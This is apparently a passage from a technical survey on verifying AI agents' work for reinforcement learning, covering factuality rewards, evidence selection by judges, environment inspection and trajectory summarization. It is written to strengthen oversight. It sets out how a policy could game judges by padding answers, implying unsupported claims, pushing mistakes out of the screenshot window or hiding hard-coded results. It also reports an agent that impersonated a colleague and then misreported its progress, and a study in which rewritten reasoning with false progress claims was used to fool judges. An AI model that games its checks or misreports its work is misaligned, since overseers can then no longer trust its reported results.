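Rewarding precision and detail without relevance produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found more general statements that were true but less relevant. A builder who tracked only precision and the number of supported facts would have chosen this model. Adding the relevance term raised the win rate back above 50%, although a large enough detail term lowered it again. Chen and colleagues set λ to zero for their main model.

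The evidence that the relevance term helps comes from another language model's preferences, because the study had no human evaluation. The study used different models to compare answers during training and for the final evaluation, so the policy hadn't trained against the evaluator directly.

### An independent reproduction

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for training models to be more factual, including the one by Chen and colleagues. They rebuilt each method as closely as the released materials allowed, applied all five to the same Llama model, and tested the results on the same biographies, fact-seeking instructions and short questions. No method fully matched its published results, and none was significantly better than the starting model overall.

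Only two gains were statistically significant, both on biographies with irrelevant claims excluded. One method achieved high precision by producing answers so short that they contained 0.4 supported claims on average. The method by Chen and colleagues scored 0.017 higher than the untrained model on F1@20, but this gain was no longer significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23.

Under the reward from Chen and colleagues, 36% of the biography responses contained claims that were true but irrelevant, and responses with more such claims tended to earn a higher reward. When asked about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him, described what garden designers do and named several famous ones. This response received 0.93 on the precision term. It came from a run without the relevance term, but a second run with the full reward behaved much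 the same. In the second run, the relevance term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3.

The 36% doesn't show that the reward caused the padding, because it is at the low end of the range for methods that answered at length (178 to 223 of the 490 biographies). This method was also trained for only 400 steps, about a tenth of the published number, and the training adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. In the run with the original setup, the reward hardly rose, and precision on biographies went from 35.8% to 36.9%, compared with a published improvement from 25.9% to 47.1%. The reproduction therefore doesn't establish what the full training would have done. Chen and colleagues' comparison of reward terms, where the win rate fell as precision rose, is better evidence that training increases padding.

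Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) had more success with a reward of this kind. In *Only Say What You Know*, they used VeriScore as the reward and raised the average F1 score of a Llama model of the same size from 61.5 to 68.0 on five benchmarks. The same training barely changed the scores of two smaller Qwen models, which went from 60.6 to 59.9 and from 65.6 to 65.2. VeriScore also produced these scores, so the Llama model's improvement could include claims that were true but irrelevant.

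Amatya and colleagues estimated how much irrelevant claims affect precision by having a language model filter them out. For models that answered at length, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the other instructions. Two of the researchers then labeled 300 claims by hand, without seeing the automatic labels. Among the claims on which they agreed, they confirmed 99% of those the filter had kept as relevant but only 55% of those it had removed as irrelevant. Because the filter also removed relevant claims, the drops in precision are upper bounds on the effect of irrelevant ones.

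The same audit found errors in the checking step. The annotators agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. A policy trained on these verdicts would lose credit for many true claims, especially those that are hard to find by searching, which would further push it toward well-known facts.

### Removing the padding

Removing duplicates is the simplest remedy. Core, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, works between the extractor and the judge. It selects a set of claims in which no claim implies another, so ten paraphrases of one fact count once. It also gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is, given a list of statements that are true of almost any subject:

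w(c) = −log P(c | trivial statements)

For biographies, the list might include the statement that the subject is a person. A claim that follows from the list has a weight near zero, so the method can leave it out. Among overlapping claims, the program chooses the combination with the greatest total weight. It keeps a detailed claim instead of its two parts if the detailed claim is less probable than the product of the parts' probabilities.

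Core lowered the FActScore of the trivial biographies from 83.0% to 36.2% and that of the repetitive ones from 78.0% to 21.9%, while normal biographies lost only 4.4 points. On medical questions, however, it also lowered the SAFE score of normal answers from 83.4% to 71.3%, and Jiang and colleagues had no human labels to show whether those answers deserved the lower score. They tested Core on fixed outputs, not against a policy learning to get around it, and the method also depends on other models to judge which claims follow from which.

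Neither step removes distinct, informative facts about the wrong subject. For example, claims naming famous garden designers don't duplicate one another or follow from the fact that Diego Suarez is a person. Jiang and colleagues suggest setting a claim's weight to zero if a model classifies its source sentence as irrelevant, but this again requires a reliable relevance filter.

The builder of any such filter has to decide how to score the claims it rejects. If the program leaves them out of both S and T, the padded answer in the example goes back to 8/11 (0.73), so padding gains nothing. However, the policy then benefits whenever the filter removes a false claim by mistake. Without its two false claims, the answer gets 8/9 (0.89), and training could favor errors that look like asides. If the program leaves rejected claims out of S but keeps them in T, the padded answer gets 8/31 (0.26). This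 heavily penalizes padding, but also every relevant claim that the filter misjudges. With a filter as unreliable as the one in the audit, that could discourage useful detail.

A builder can also judge relevance once for the whole answer and multiply the factual score by the result instead of adding a small bonus. An irrelevant answer would then earn little or nothing, however many true claims it contained. But one mistaken verdict can erase the credit for a good answer, and the relevance judge has to read the policy's full text.

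Scoring an answer against a fixed checklist avoids rewarding it simply for containing more claims. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes a system that samples eight answers to each question from the untrained model, extracts their claims and checks them against Wikipedia. It then removes duplicates and unimportant facts, and the rest become the checklist. During training, the recall reward is the share of the checklist that the policy's answer states correctly. If the checklist concerns an attorney's career, facts about immigration law do not increase this reward.

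The checklist can't detect false claims about anything it doesn't cover, so the system adds a truthfulness reward, the average score that a small model gives to all the claims in the answer. Used alone, this reward made the policy's answers cautious. On one benchmark, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On another, a judge preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained model's only 15.3% of the time. Putting a quarter of the weight on recall, a quarter on precision within the checklist and half on truthfulness brought precision on the first benchmark to 55.2% and recall to 68.1%, and the win rate on the second to 65.5%.

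Safe, irrelevant claims can still raise the average truthfulness score, so the checklist reduces the incentive to pad but does not remove it. The system's length penalty reduces it further. Because the checklist comes from the untrained model's own answers, a correct fact that the model never produced does not increase recall. A builder who wants the policy to learn new facts from a search tool would need a checklist from another source.

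Training an extractor for reinforcement learning could make extraction both faster and more accurate. Speed matters because the extractor must process every answer the policy produces. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per response, and Chen and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by running a large general-purpose model on many sentences at once. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* uses a lightweight extraction model and needs no search during training. Its parallel version computes a reward in about two seconds.

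Accuracy is harder to ensure because an extractor trained on ordinary answers may never have seen the repetition, lists of titles and overloaded clauses that a policy produces after many updates. The training examples should include these and answers with no checkable claims, and the builder should add new examples as the policy's style changes. Yu and colleagues greatly improved their grader with task-specific training, but that grader checked short criteria about images, which is easier than listing every claim in a long answer.

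A better extractor wouldn't solve the relevance problem, because it would extract irrelevant facts as accurately as relevant ones. Chen and colleagues used different extractors for training and final evaluation, but the padding still didn't show up in their precision figures. It showed up in the win rate, because that measured something other than the number of true claims.

### True claims arranged to mislead

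All the remedies so far check claims one at a time or compare them for overlap. An answer can pass all these checks and still leave the reader with a false belief. For example, a report on a hospital might say, "The cardiac ward hired a new director in May. Deaths on the ward rose in June." Suppose both statements are true, but deaths rose because a nearby hospital closed and sent over its sickest patients. A reader will probably blame the director. The extractor returns two claims, the judge finds support for both, and the answer gets full marks for precision.

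The score depends only on S and T, so reordering the claims does not change it. A report can mislead by opening with a minor success and leaving a serious failure for the last line, or by presenting events in an order that suggests the wrong cause. Splitting the answer into claims makes this harder to detect because it separates sentences that are misleading only when read together. The extractor may also drop words such as "however" and "as a result" when it rewrites each claim to stand alone.

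Common standards for extraction discourage the extractor from reporting what an answer merely suggests. Wanner and colleagues count an extracted claim as valid only if the original sentence supports it. Core requires a set share of the selected claims to follow from their source text. These rules sensibly stop an extractor from inventing claims. But neither sentence about the hospital says that the director caused the deaths, so a careful extractor will leave that claim out.

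This gives a policy an incentive to imply claims it can't support instead of stating them. If an answer with 8 of 10 claims supported also states that the director caused the deaths, the precision term falls from 8/11 to 8/12, or from 0.73 to 0.67. If the answer only suggests this, the precision term stays at 0.73. The suggestion may also raise the total reward if a second part of the reward favors answers with a clear explanation. None of the training experiments described here measured whether policies learn to do this, so it remains a prediction based on how the reward works.

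A builder could ask the extractor to list implied causes, sequences and comparisons separately from the stated claims, and have the judge check them against the evidence. This risks penalizing honest answers for conclusions that only the extractor drew. Until someone has measured how often these results are right, they are safer as a warning for human reviewers than as part of the reward. A builder could also give a judge the whole answer and the retrieved evidence, and ask which important conclusions a reader would draw and whether the evidence supports them, but that judge would again be exposed to the policy's own wording.

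Human audits need the same change. The annotators in the reproduction saw each claim with its original sentence and the neighboring ones, but they labeled claims individually. An auditor looking for misleading arrangements has to read the complete answer, write down what it led them to believe, and compare that with the evidence. This may still miss an unfavorable fact that never became a claim, so the auditor also has to check the original record.

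## Selecting screenshots, files and other evidence

The record of an agent's run may contain an unfavorable fact that the final answer leaves out, but the judge sees that fact only if the evidence selector passes it on. A policy could influence what the selector omits by changing which parts of the run look recent or relevant.

### Rules for choosing what the judge reads

The simplest rule is to keep the end of the run. According to Rosset and colleagues, the judge for WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, receives all the screenshots from a short run but only the last 30 from a longer one. In a run with 121 screenshots, that is about a quarter. The judge also receives the agent's final answer, but not the list of actions. An early mistake in a long run therefore reaches the judge only if one of the last 30 screenshots still shows it.

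A policy could gain from this rule by continuing to scroll or click after a mistake until it is more than 30 screenshots old. This is an inference from how the rule works, and nobody has tested whether training produces this behavior. If longer runs hide more mistakes and therefore score better, training will favor longer runs unless the reward penalizes extra steps.

WebJudge extracts key points from the task, then keeps the screenshots it rates most relevant to the task as a whole. Rosset and colleagues give the limit as five screenshots in one place and roughly 30 to 50 in another. WebJudge withholds the agent's final answer because that answer may describe things that never happened.

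Under this rule, higher-ranking screenshots can displace others. Suppose the judge receives five screenshots, and the page with the unrequested warranty ranks third. If the agent opens three more product pages that rank above it, the warranty page drops to sixth and the judge doesn't receive it. A policy could therefore gain by producing many screens that closely match the wording of the task, though this too is an untested inference. The judge also receives the full list of actions, which offers some protection, but only if the list names the buttons the agent clicked instead of giving their coordinates.

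Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier selects the most relevant screenshots for each criterion in a rubric. This should make it harder to crowd out a particular piece of evidence, because extra product pages can't take the places reserved for a criterion about payment. But a harmful action that no criterion covers has no reserved places. A policy could gain from mistakes of this kind, although nobody has tested this either.

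Relevance can also determine which files a judge opens. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentHorizon* that PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate research papers, uses a hierarchical rubric. A grader for this kind of work can rank the submitted files by relevance to a criterion and read only the first few. The policy would have more control over this ranking than over screenshots, because it writes the file names, the comments and the code itself. It could put polished code in files whose names match the rubric and leave a hard-coded result in a file with a dull name. This too is an inference. A builder could reduce the risk by starting from the script that produces the results and tracing the files it loads.

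### How the Universal Verifier works

The Universal Verifier, which Rosset and colleagues at Microsoft Research described in April 2026, starts by writing a rubric from the task alone, before any model sees the run. In early versions, a single call wrote the rubric and scored the run, and the model tended to write lenient criteria that the run already met.

The rubric must also stick to what the user requested. One task asked for a music event on Eventbrite and songs by its artists on Spotify. An older rubric also required ticket information and links, so a good run earned only 5 of 9 points. The improved rubric gave the same run 5 of 6. Some criteria are conditional. For example, the price of a window seat counts only if a direct flight exists. The process score, which measures how well the agent carried out the task, is

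r = points earned / points available

with both sums covering only the criteria that apply.

A model scores the rubric twice, first using only the text record of the agent's actions and then with evidence from the screenshots. Rosset and colleagues use two passes because a model that sees the screenshots may use them to support a claim that the agent made without any basis. A difference between the passes marks a claim for closer inspection, and the screenshots take precedence over the agent's account. In one run, the agent reported a 6.2% improvement from a research paper, although the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%.

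Selection takes place between these passes. A model scores every screenshot against every criterion, producing a relevance matrix with T + 1 rows (one per screenshot) and N columns (one per criterion). For each criterion, the program takes the k highest-scoring screenshots, preferring later ones when scores are tied. Once a screenshot scores above 7 for a criterion, the program can also ignore earlier ones that score below 5. A model then extracts the evidence that each selected screenshot provides for that criterion.

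A run that Rosset and colleagues call typical had 47 screenshots, 3 criteria and a k of 5, and took 65 model calls. The relevance scorer, which can be a smaller model, scored all 47 screenshots. Because some were relevant to more than one criterion, 10 different screenshots went on to closer analysis. If the scorer misses a small but decisive detail in one of the other 37, the rescoring may never receive it.

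Preferring later screenshots makes sense when a newer page replaces an older one, but an order summary may show a total without listing the warranty that an earlier page showed. A policy could raise its score by ending on pages that look relevant but contain little detail, although this is untested.

A separate call looks for side effects, meaning lasting changes that the user didn't request. A rubric written in advance can't list them all. In one run, the user asked for a comparison of shipping options, and the agent also put the product in the shopping cart. This check partly compensates for the lack of reserved places for actions outside the rubric.

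The last verdict is a yes or no on whether the user got what they wanted, and it can differ from the process score. An agent that meets a login wall and reports it clearly can earn full process credit without completing the task. A builder who uses the process score as a reward should therefore check whether the policy starts running into obstacles more often.

### What lowered the false positive rate

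Rosset and colleagues compared the three graders with human labels on two fixed sets of runs by the agent Fara-7B. In-house experts labeled 140 runs, and outside annotators labeled another 106. Of the runs whose final outcome was labeled a failure, WebVoyager's judge accepted 45% in the first set and 60% in the second. WebJudge accepted 22% and 40%, and the Universal Verifier accepted 1% and 8%.

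These graders used different models, which explains part of the gap. Rosset and colleagues also tested the graders with other models, which allows some comparisons on the same model. The table gives the false positive rates on the 140 in-house runs.

| Model | WebVoyager | WebJudge | Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | not tested | 36% |
| o4-mini | not tested | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 7% | 0 to 1% |

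The Universal Verifier does better in every row, but with GPT-4o it still accepts more than a third of the failed runs. Getting that rate near zero required both the new design and a strong model. With GPT-5.2, the other graders also rejected many more of the successful runs. WebVoyager's judge rejected 44% of them and WebJudge 57%, compared with 32% for the Universal Verifier.

Rosset and colleagues attribute the advantage to the architecture. The table partly supports this, but the architecture combines a new rubric, two scoring passes, a check for side effects and a new selection rule. The researchers estimate that better rubric design alone produced about half of the improvement in agreement with people. No experiment changed only the selection rule, so its contribution is unknown.

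The data may also make the verifier look more accurate than it is. The 1% comes from the in-house set, which the designer used to improve the verifier over 32 experiments. The 8% relies on labels that the outside annotators gave after reading the verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 34 judgments about outcomes, 31 of them from success to failure. Against their original labels, the verifier's false positive rate was 5%, but it rejected 62% of the runs that they had considered successful. Some of the changes were real corrections. One annotator had accepted a run in which the agent looked for the cheapest suitable Porsche, but the annotator then noticed a cheaper one in the agent's search results.

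The verifier's false positive rate is therefore low whether the labels come from before or after the annotators saw its verdicts, but the share of good runs it rejects depends heavily on which set of labels is used. None of these tests involved an attack on the relevance scorer or a policy trained against the verifier. The 1 to 8% range comes from one agent that had no chance to adapt, so it may not hold during training.

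### Near misses in long recordings

*AgentHorizon*, published in October 2026, tests judges on mistakes that are easy to miss in a long record. Professional annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions for desktop tasks and recorded themselves carrying out both. A recording paired with its own instruction is a positive example, and the same recording paired with the other instruction is a negative one. After review, the benchmark had 1,373 judging tasks (523 positive and 850 negative), with a median length of 121 steps.

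The negative examples show competent, finished work that doesn't match the request. In one, the instruction calls for a logo with a triangular accent, but the 115-step recording shows a pentagon, which the person recolors and exports as requested. A selector that looks for the color choice and the export will find convincing evidence of both, but the judge also has to check the shape. When Lù and colleagues removed the instruction, Qwen 3.6 27B classified about 99% of both the positive and the negative examples as successful.

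They also tried removing other parts of the input. The judge's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative examples, was 49.1% with only the instruction and the final screenshot, and 57.7% with the instruction and the action list but no screenshots. Guessing gives 50%. The 49.1% result shows how little the end of a run can reveal about this kind of mistake, though WebVoyager's 30 screenshots contain far more information than a single one.

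A builder can also let the judge search for evidence. Lù and colleagues compared judges that received the whole recording in one call with judges that used a coding agent's tools to open screenshots and read the log. The table covers the 528 hardest examples.

| Model | How it reads the recording | Balanced accuracy | Good examples accepted | Bad examples rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | All at once | 68.6% | 56.4% | 80.7% |
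| GPT-5.5 | By searching | 80.9% | 71.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | All at once | 77.6% | 93.8% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | By searching | 70.4% | 75.3% | 65.4% |

Searching helped GPT-5.5 on both kinds of examples. Qwen's overall score fell because it rejected more good recordings, though its false positive rate improved slightly, from 38.5% to 34.6%. Gemma 4 31B accepted 68.1% of the bad examples when it searched, but 42.9% when it received everything. Across the full benchmark, Gemma opened an average of one screenshot per recording, the minimum requested in the prompt, while GPT-5.5 opened about 12. A judge that searches therefore also selects its own evidence, and it may stop looking too early.

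The judges in this comparison differed in more than how their screenshots were selected. Judges that received everything saw smaller images, which for Qwen were merged into groups of four. Judges that searched depended on the software that gave them tools, and Qwen's balanced accuracy when searching ranged from 51.2% to 71.6% across three software packages.

The recordings also came from people who had no reason to deceive the judge. The searching judges start with a text log of the actions and open screenshots when the log is unclear. A policy trained against such a judge could gain if its mistakes looked routine in the log. This is an inference, because the benchmark has no policy that learns from the verdicts.

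Unrequested actions were particularly difficult to identify. In one example, the recording included a post to an all-staff channel that the instruction hadn't requested. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording, but GPT-5.5 rejected it. Across all the examples with harmful side effects, though, GPT-5.5 both rejected the recording and named the right kind of error only 24.1% of the time, the best result of any searching judge. That figure leaves out recordings GPT-5.5 rejected without naming the right kind of error, but the result still supports the Universal Verifier's use of a separate check.

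### Inspecting the environment

No selection rule can recover a fact that is missing from the record. For example, a screenshot can show an edited document even though the agent never saved the file. Two research groups have built systems, both called VeriCUA, that inspect the environment after the agent stops.

The first *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lets a verifier read files, databases, settings and the current screen. The software labels each piece of evidence as attested (a file read, or a screenshot taken after the relevant action) or asserted (the agent's own report, or a screenshot taken before the action). The verifier can use asserted evidence to decide where to look, but not as sole proof that the agent met a requirement. This rule addresses the weakness in judges that believe an agent's rewritten reasoning.

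The verifier marks each requirement as met, unmet or unknown. One confirmation from stored data is enough for "met", while "unmet" needs refutations from two separate checks. The run succeeds only if the agent met every mandatory requirement. If some requirements remain unknown and none is unmet, the verifier abstains, which counts as a failure in the results.

On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, this system had a false positive rate of 13.9%, compared with 27.9% for a judge that saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. On scientific software, the rates were 5.4% and 24.8%. The system abstained on 22% of the OSWorld runs and 30% of the scientific software runs. A judge with one screenshot is a weak baseline, so the gap doesn't show how much better the system is than a careful selector. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of the 28 reported false positives on OSWorld to mistakes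 in the benchmark's checker.

A small test on Android tasks compared a verifier with and without access to stored data. When the verifier could use only the interface, it accepted 3 of 41 failed runs and recognized 57.6% of the successful ones. Letting it also read files and databases raised the share of successful runs it recognized to 87.9%, while the number of failed runs it accepted stayed at 3. In this test, direct access mainly helped the verifier confirm successes that it couldn't confirm through the interface.

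Sun and colleagues also differ from Rosset and colleagues on when to write the rubric. Their verifier inspects the environment or the recording before writing it, because a request to save a note doesn't specify where the application stores notes. Every mandatory requirement must still follow from the instruction. But something the agent left behind could lead the verifier to an easier interpretation of the task, a risk that nobody has measured. A builder could avoid this by fixing the requirements first and using the inspection only to find out where to check them.

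The second *VeriCUA*, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), uses two models. A judge reads the action history and the latest screenshots, writes a few checks and marks each one as satisfied, violated or unresolved. It can send the unresolved checks to a second model, the Probe, which clicks through the live environment to look for evidence. The Probe has at most two rounds of 15 steps.

Wang and colleagues trained the judge to decide when a search is worthwhile. A correct verdict earns 1.0 without the Probe and 0.7 with it. A wrong verdict costs 0.7 without the Probe and 0.3 with it. If the judge would be right with probability p without a search and q after one, searching pays only when

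q > 1.7p − 0.4

A judge that is 80% likely to be right should therefore search only if this would make it more than 96% likely to be right. A judge that is 50% likely to be right should search even if the search adds nothing, because searching reduces the penalty for a wrong verdict. A builder who worries more about false positives than about cost could change these rewards.

On OSWorld, the trained judge's verdicts matched the benchmark's programmed checks 74.1% of the time without the Probe and 82.0% with up to two rounds of it. Part of this gain may come simply from having fewer "uncertain" verdicts, which can't match either outcome.

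Wang and colleagues then used the verdicts as the reward in reinforcement learning for another agent, which led to some real improvement. The share of tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts, according to the benchmark's own checks, rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, compared with 45.7% when the same system used an untrained judge.

During this training, however, the judge called the Probe only about 4% of the time. Most rewards relied on the action history and the latest screenshots, a handoff much like WebVoyager's. The verdicts matched the programmed checks 81.4% of the time. Since the false negative rate was 4.6% and 0.4% of verdicts were unresolved, the judge must have accepted a failed run in at least 13 of every 100 verdicts. Wang and colleagues don't report whether the agent learned to produce the kinds of failed runs that the judge accepted.

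### When the live state is still available

After a run, the live state lasts until someone resets or reuses the environment. A developer who trains agents in virtual machines can inspect it immediately or save a snapshot. In the Android experiments by Sun and colleagues, restoring a snapshot took about 15 seconds, so several verifiers could examine the same end state. A run on a public website may leave no comparable state to restore.

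Repeating the agent's actions is a poor way to verify the original run. Wang and colleagues point out that a repeated run can end differently, and that identical screenshots can hide different data. They evaluated only runs whose outcome stayed the same in six repetitions, so their agreement figures exclude the least stable runs, which may be harder to verify.

If only a recording remains, the verifier can check only what the recording captured. On recordings from WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, the first VeriCUA couldn't settle 23% of runs by exploring the evidence, so for those it used a verdict that a model had given earlier after a single reading. A builder who wants to check the environment later therefore has to save it during the run.

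The final state also may not show which account the agent consulted or in what order it acted. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) describe a verifier called Sauron that reads both the final state and the record of the run. In their main example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report, and the agent says it has done so. The saved report gives $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent retrieved during the run give $1,832.48, so the verifier needs both sources to find the mistake.

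Sauron's investigator uses small, targeted queries to find evidence and then proposes claims. Each claim includes an evidence type and a source location, which the system uses to retrieve the original content. The system compares exact values mechanically and sends other claims to a separate model, which receives only the claim and the cited content. Another check accepts the investigator's verdict on a criterion only if verified claims support it. If the investigator runs out of time or queries, the remaining criteria count as unmet.

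Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 fixed runs of a personal assistant, with human labels for 2,586 criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet criteria, and 94% of those it marked as unmet were. Gandalf, a judge that inspects the final state but not the record, reached 94% and 90% on the same measures at a higher cost. Access to both the final state and the record isn't enough for a judge to do well. Agent-as-a-Judge could also inspect both, but its F1 score, which combines those two measures, was 0.52, compared with 0.96 for Sauron. Sauron also did well in a test with planted faults.

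Checking claims against their sources protects against misstatements, but it can't add a claim the investigator never considered. Counting unresolved criteria as unmet helps when a criterion requires something to exist, such as a saved file. It may help less when a criterion forbids something, such as sending extra messages, because a search that misses one can look like evidence that the agent complied.

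### What a judge with access reads

A judge that explores the environment reads text that a fixed handoff might leave out, including files, database entries, emails and web pages that the agent didn't open. The policy may have written some of this text, and outsiders may have written the rest. Inspecting the state doesn't remove the policy's influence, because the policy helped create that state. For example, a file read can prove that the agent saved a note saying that all tests passed, but not that they passed. A label such as "attested" should therefore cover only the text's existence, and the builder should check the text's claims separately.

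A judge with tools can also alter what it inspects. Sun and colleagues let their verifier run only approved read-only commands, and they compare the stored data before and after the check. Wang and colleagues let the Probe click through the live interface and rely on its prompt to stop it from changing anything. The desktop version of the prompt also includes the computer's password.

The Probe creates another handoff, because the judge receives only selected screenshots and the Probe's updates on the checks. The judge is prompted to accept the Probe's assessment by default and to overrule it only when a screenshot clearly contradicts it. Text that misleads the Probe could therefore decide the reward even if the judge never reads it, although Wang and colleagues did not test this.

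## Summarizing a long trajectory and choosing who writes the summary

The Probe sends the judge a short written account of what it found, and a summarizer does the same for an entire run. Because a summarizer writes new sentences, its summary can contain statements that the run doesn't support. How often this happens depends on the choice of summarizer and how it condenses the run.

### Splitting, summarizing and merging

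A run of hundreds of steps can be too long for a model to read at once, and models use distant details less reliably as their input grows. Builders therefore often use hierarchical summarization. A program splits the record into parts, a model summarizes each part, and another model call merges the summaries into one account for the judge. Very long records may need several rounds of merging.

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025) how Anthropic applies this technique to computer use, a capability it launched in October 2024 that lets its models carry out tasks on a computer. A model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries. They present the method as promising but early research with room to improve. Omissions also matter less in monitoring than in judging, because a sign of misuse lost from one summary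 may appear again in the next interaction, while a judge scores each run from a single summary.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studied how agents' behavior changed during training, shows how much such a system can compress its material. Gemini 2.5 Flash cut each trajectory from about 50,000 tokens to 10,000. A second step cut the 36 summaries in each training batch from about 360,000 tokens in total to 10,000. That left an average of about 280 tokens per trajectory, or one for every 180 in the original. The prompt for summarizing single trajectories emphasized strategic decisions and anomalous behavior, so a mistake that looked ordinary was less likely to be kept.

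A summarizer can also work through the run in order and update one summary as it goes. *PRInTS* (2025) uses a summary of this kind in a model that scores the steps of an information-seeking agent:

h_t = LLM(q, h_{t−1}, o_{t−1}, s_t, a_t)

Here q is the question, h_{t−1} is the previous summary, o_{t−1} is the latest tool response, and (s_t, a_t) is the agent's current step. Every update rewrites the summary, so an early fact lasts only if every update keeps it. If each update keeps a fact with probability r, the fact survives k updates with probability r^k. With r at 95%, it survives 20 updates only 36% of the time. Splitting the run, summarizing each part, and merging the summaries once puts the fact through two rewritings, so it survives 90% of the time at the same r, although r is probably lower when one merge condenses dozens of summaries.

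A rolling summary gives the model reading a late step some information about the early ones, which a model reading only one part lacks. This information is useful because an error and its symptom often fall in different parts. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median distance from the error to its visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A judge could still use that evidence if the summarizer kept it.

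In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. If a program split this run into parts, the renaming would fall in an early part and most of the waiting in later ones. The merged summary might say that the agent contacted Alex Turner and received no answer, which would make the agent seem blameless and omit its unauthorized change to a shared system. The agent might even do well on a process score like the Universal Verifier's, which can give full credit for reporting an obstacle clearly. A builder can reduce this risk by giving each part's summarizer the task description and a mechanically produced list of all earlier actions.

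### How "not checked" becomes "verified"

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug and confirm the fix with a set of tests. It edits the file and starts the tests, but the command times out, and the agent writes that the tests should pass now. The summarizer writes that the agent fixed the bug and ran the tests without any failures. The merge shortens this to "fixed the bug and verified the fix", and the judge gives full credit. This error arose without deception. The summarizer treated the absence of reported failures as a test result, and the merge removed the wording that might have prompted the judge to ask for the test output.

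Min and Chen measured how often summaries written for context compaction contain statements without a source (*Prune the Summary, Not the History*, October 2026). In context compaction, a summary replaces an agent's older history so that the agent can keep working. Of the 29 compaction prompts they collected from widely used agent systems, 21 request decisions or next steps as well as facts. The compressor, the model that writes the summary, therefore has to interpret the run as well as record it.

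An agent then attempted 90 tasks three times each in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps, using the compaction prompt from the agent system OpenClaw. A classifier checked whether each summary entry had a source in the environment's outputs or the previous summary.

| Section of the summary | Entries | Without a source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
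| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-do items | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

These percentages are upper bounds because the classifier tended to miss sources. The last one is also inflated because OpenClaw automatically copies the user's task into the pending requests of every summary, and the study doesn't count the task as a source. With 667 summaries, these copies could account for almost half of the pending-request entries.

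Of the 270 runs, 44 failed, and Min and Chen had language models trace each failure to the action responsible. They excluded nine runs because the benchmark's own solution to the task was inconsistent with its data. In 29 of the remaining 35, the agent had acted on a specific entry in the summary. The environment's outputs supported only 4 of these entries, contradicted 3, and neither supported nor contradicted the other 22. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the movie titles the friend had requested. The summary recorded the remaining work as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found. In another, the summary gave a payment total that didn't match the transactions, and the agent used that total in its answer.

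The 35 runs are not independent, since nine of them came from one task template. When Min and Chen counted each combination of template and failure pattern only once, 15 of 19 cases followed a summary entry. The tracing also doesn't prove that the summary caused every failure. In one task, all three runs contained the same unsupported entry, but one succeeded. In a separate sample, entries without a source were only slightly less accurate, with 90.6% correct compared with 92.2% of those with a source.

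These summaries went back to the agent, but a summary for a judge must meet a stricter standard. A sensible plan can help an agent even if nothing in the record supports it. But a plan to save a file is not evidence that the agent saved it, so a summary for a judge should leave plans out or label them clearly.

Min and Chen delete entries without a source before the agent sees the summary. This raised the share of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs by 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points across four combinations of model and benchmark. Their method accepts the previous summary as a source, so an unsupported statement that gets through once counts as supported from then on. A builder who adapts the method for judging should accept only the original record as a source. Even then, the filter would keep an entry that cites a real observation but draws the wrong conclusion from it.

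The summarizer's instructions can also help keep uncertainty visible. *GenMem* (2026) turns past runs into reusable notes and gives each summary a separate field for weak evidence. If a run contains only a final answer, the summarizer must mark it as low in evidence and not invent a procedure. In *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026), the summarizer must describe observable actions and edits without inferring whether they were correct. It also receives the reference solution to help it match files across agents' runs. A judging pipeline should withhold the reference solution from the summarizer for the same reason it withholds the target from an extractor.

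A builder could go further and require every statement to list its source step numbers and a status: observed in the record, reported by the agent, or not checked. Code could then reject any merge that raises a status, such as from "not checked" to "observed". In the example with the timed-out tests, the first summarizer would still have to choose the right status, but no later merge could raise it.

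### The policy's account of its own work

The builder can assign the summary to the policy itself, another copy of it, a separate model or fixed code. If a model writes the summary, the builder also has to decide whether to trust that model. A model is trusted if its operators are confident that it will not deliberately misreport, and untrusted if they lack that confidence, even if it is honest. A trusted model may still be careless or easily confused, and injected text in the logs can mislead it.

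The policy has the most information about the run, but it also benefits the most from a favorable account. Its stated reasoning describes each step as it goes, so a judge that reads this reasoning is reading the policy's own favorable summary, even if nobody requested one.

*Gaming the Judge* measured the effect on 800 web runs covering 659 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote the agent's reasoning in five ways, and nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, judged the results. Two rewrites changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more reflective. The other three added false claims of progress, attributed problems to the website, or reinterpreted the task so that the agent's actions seemed to fit it.

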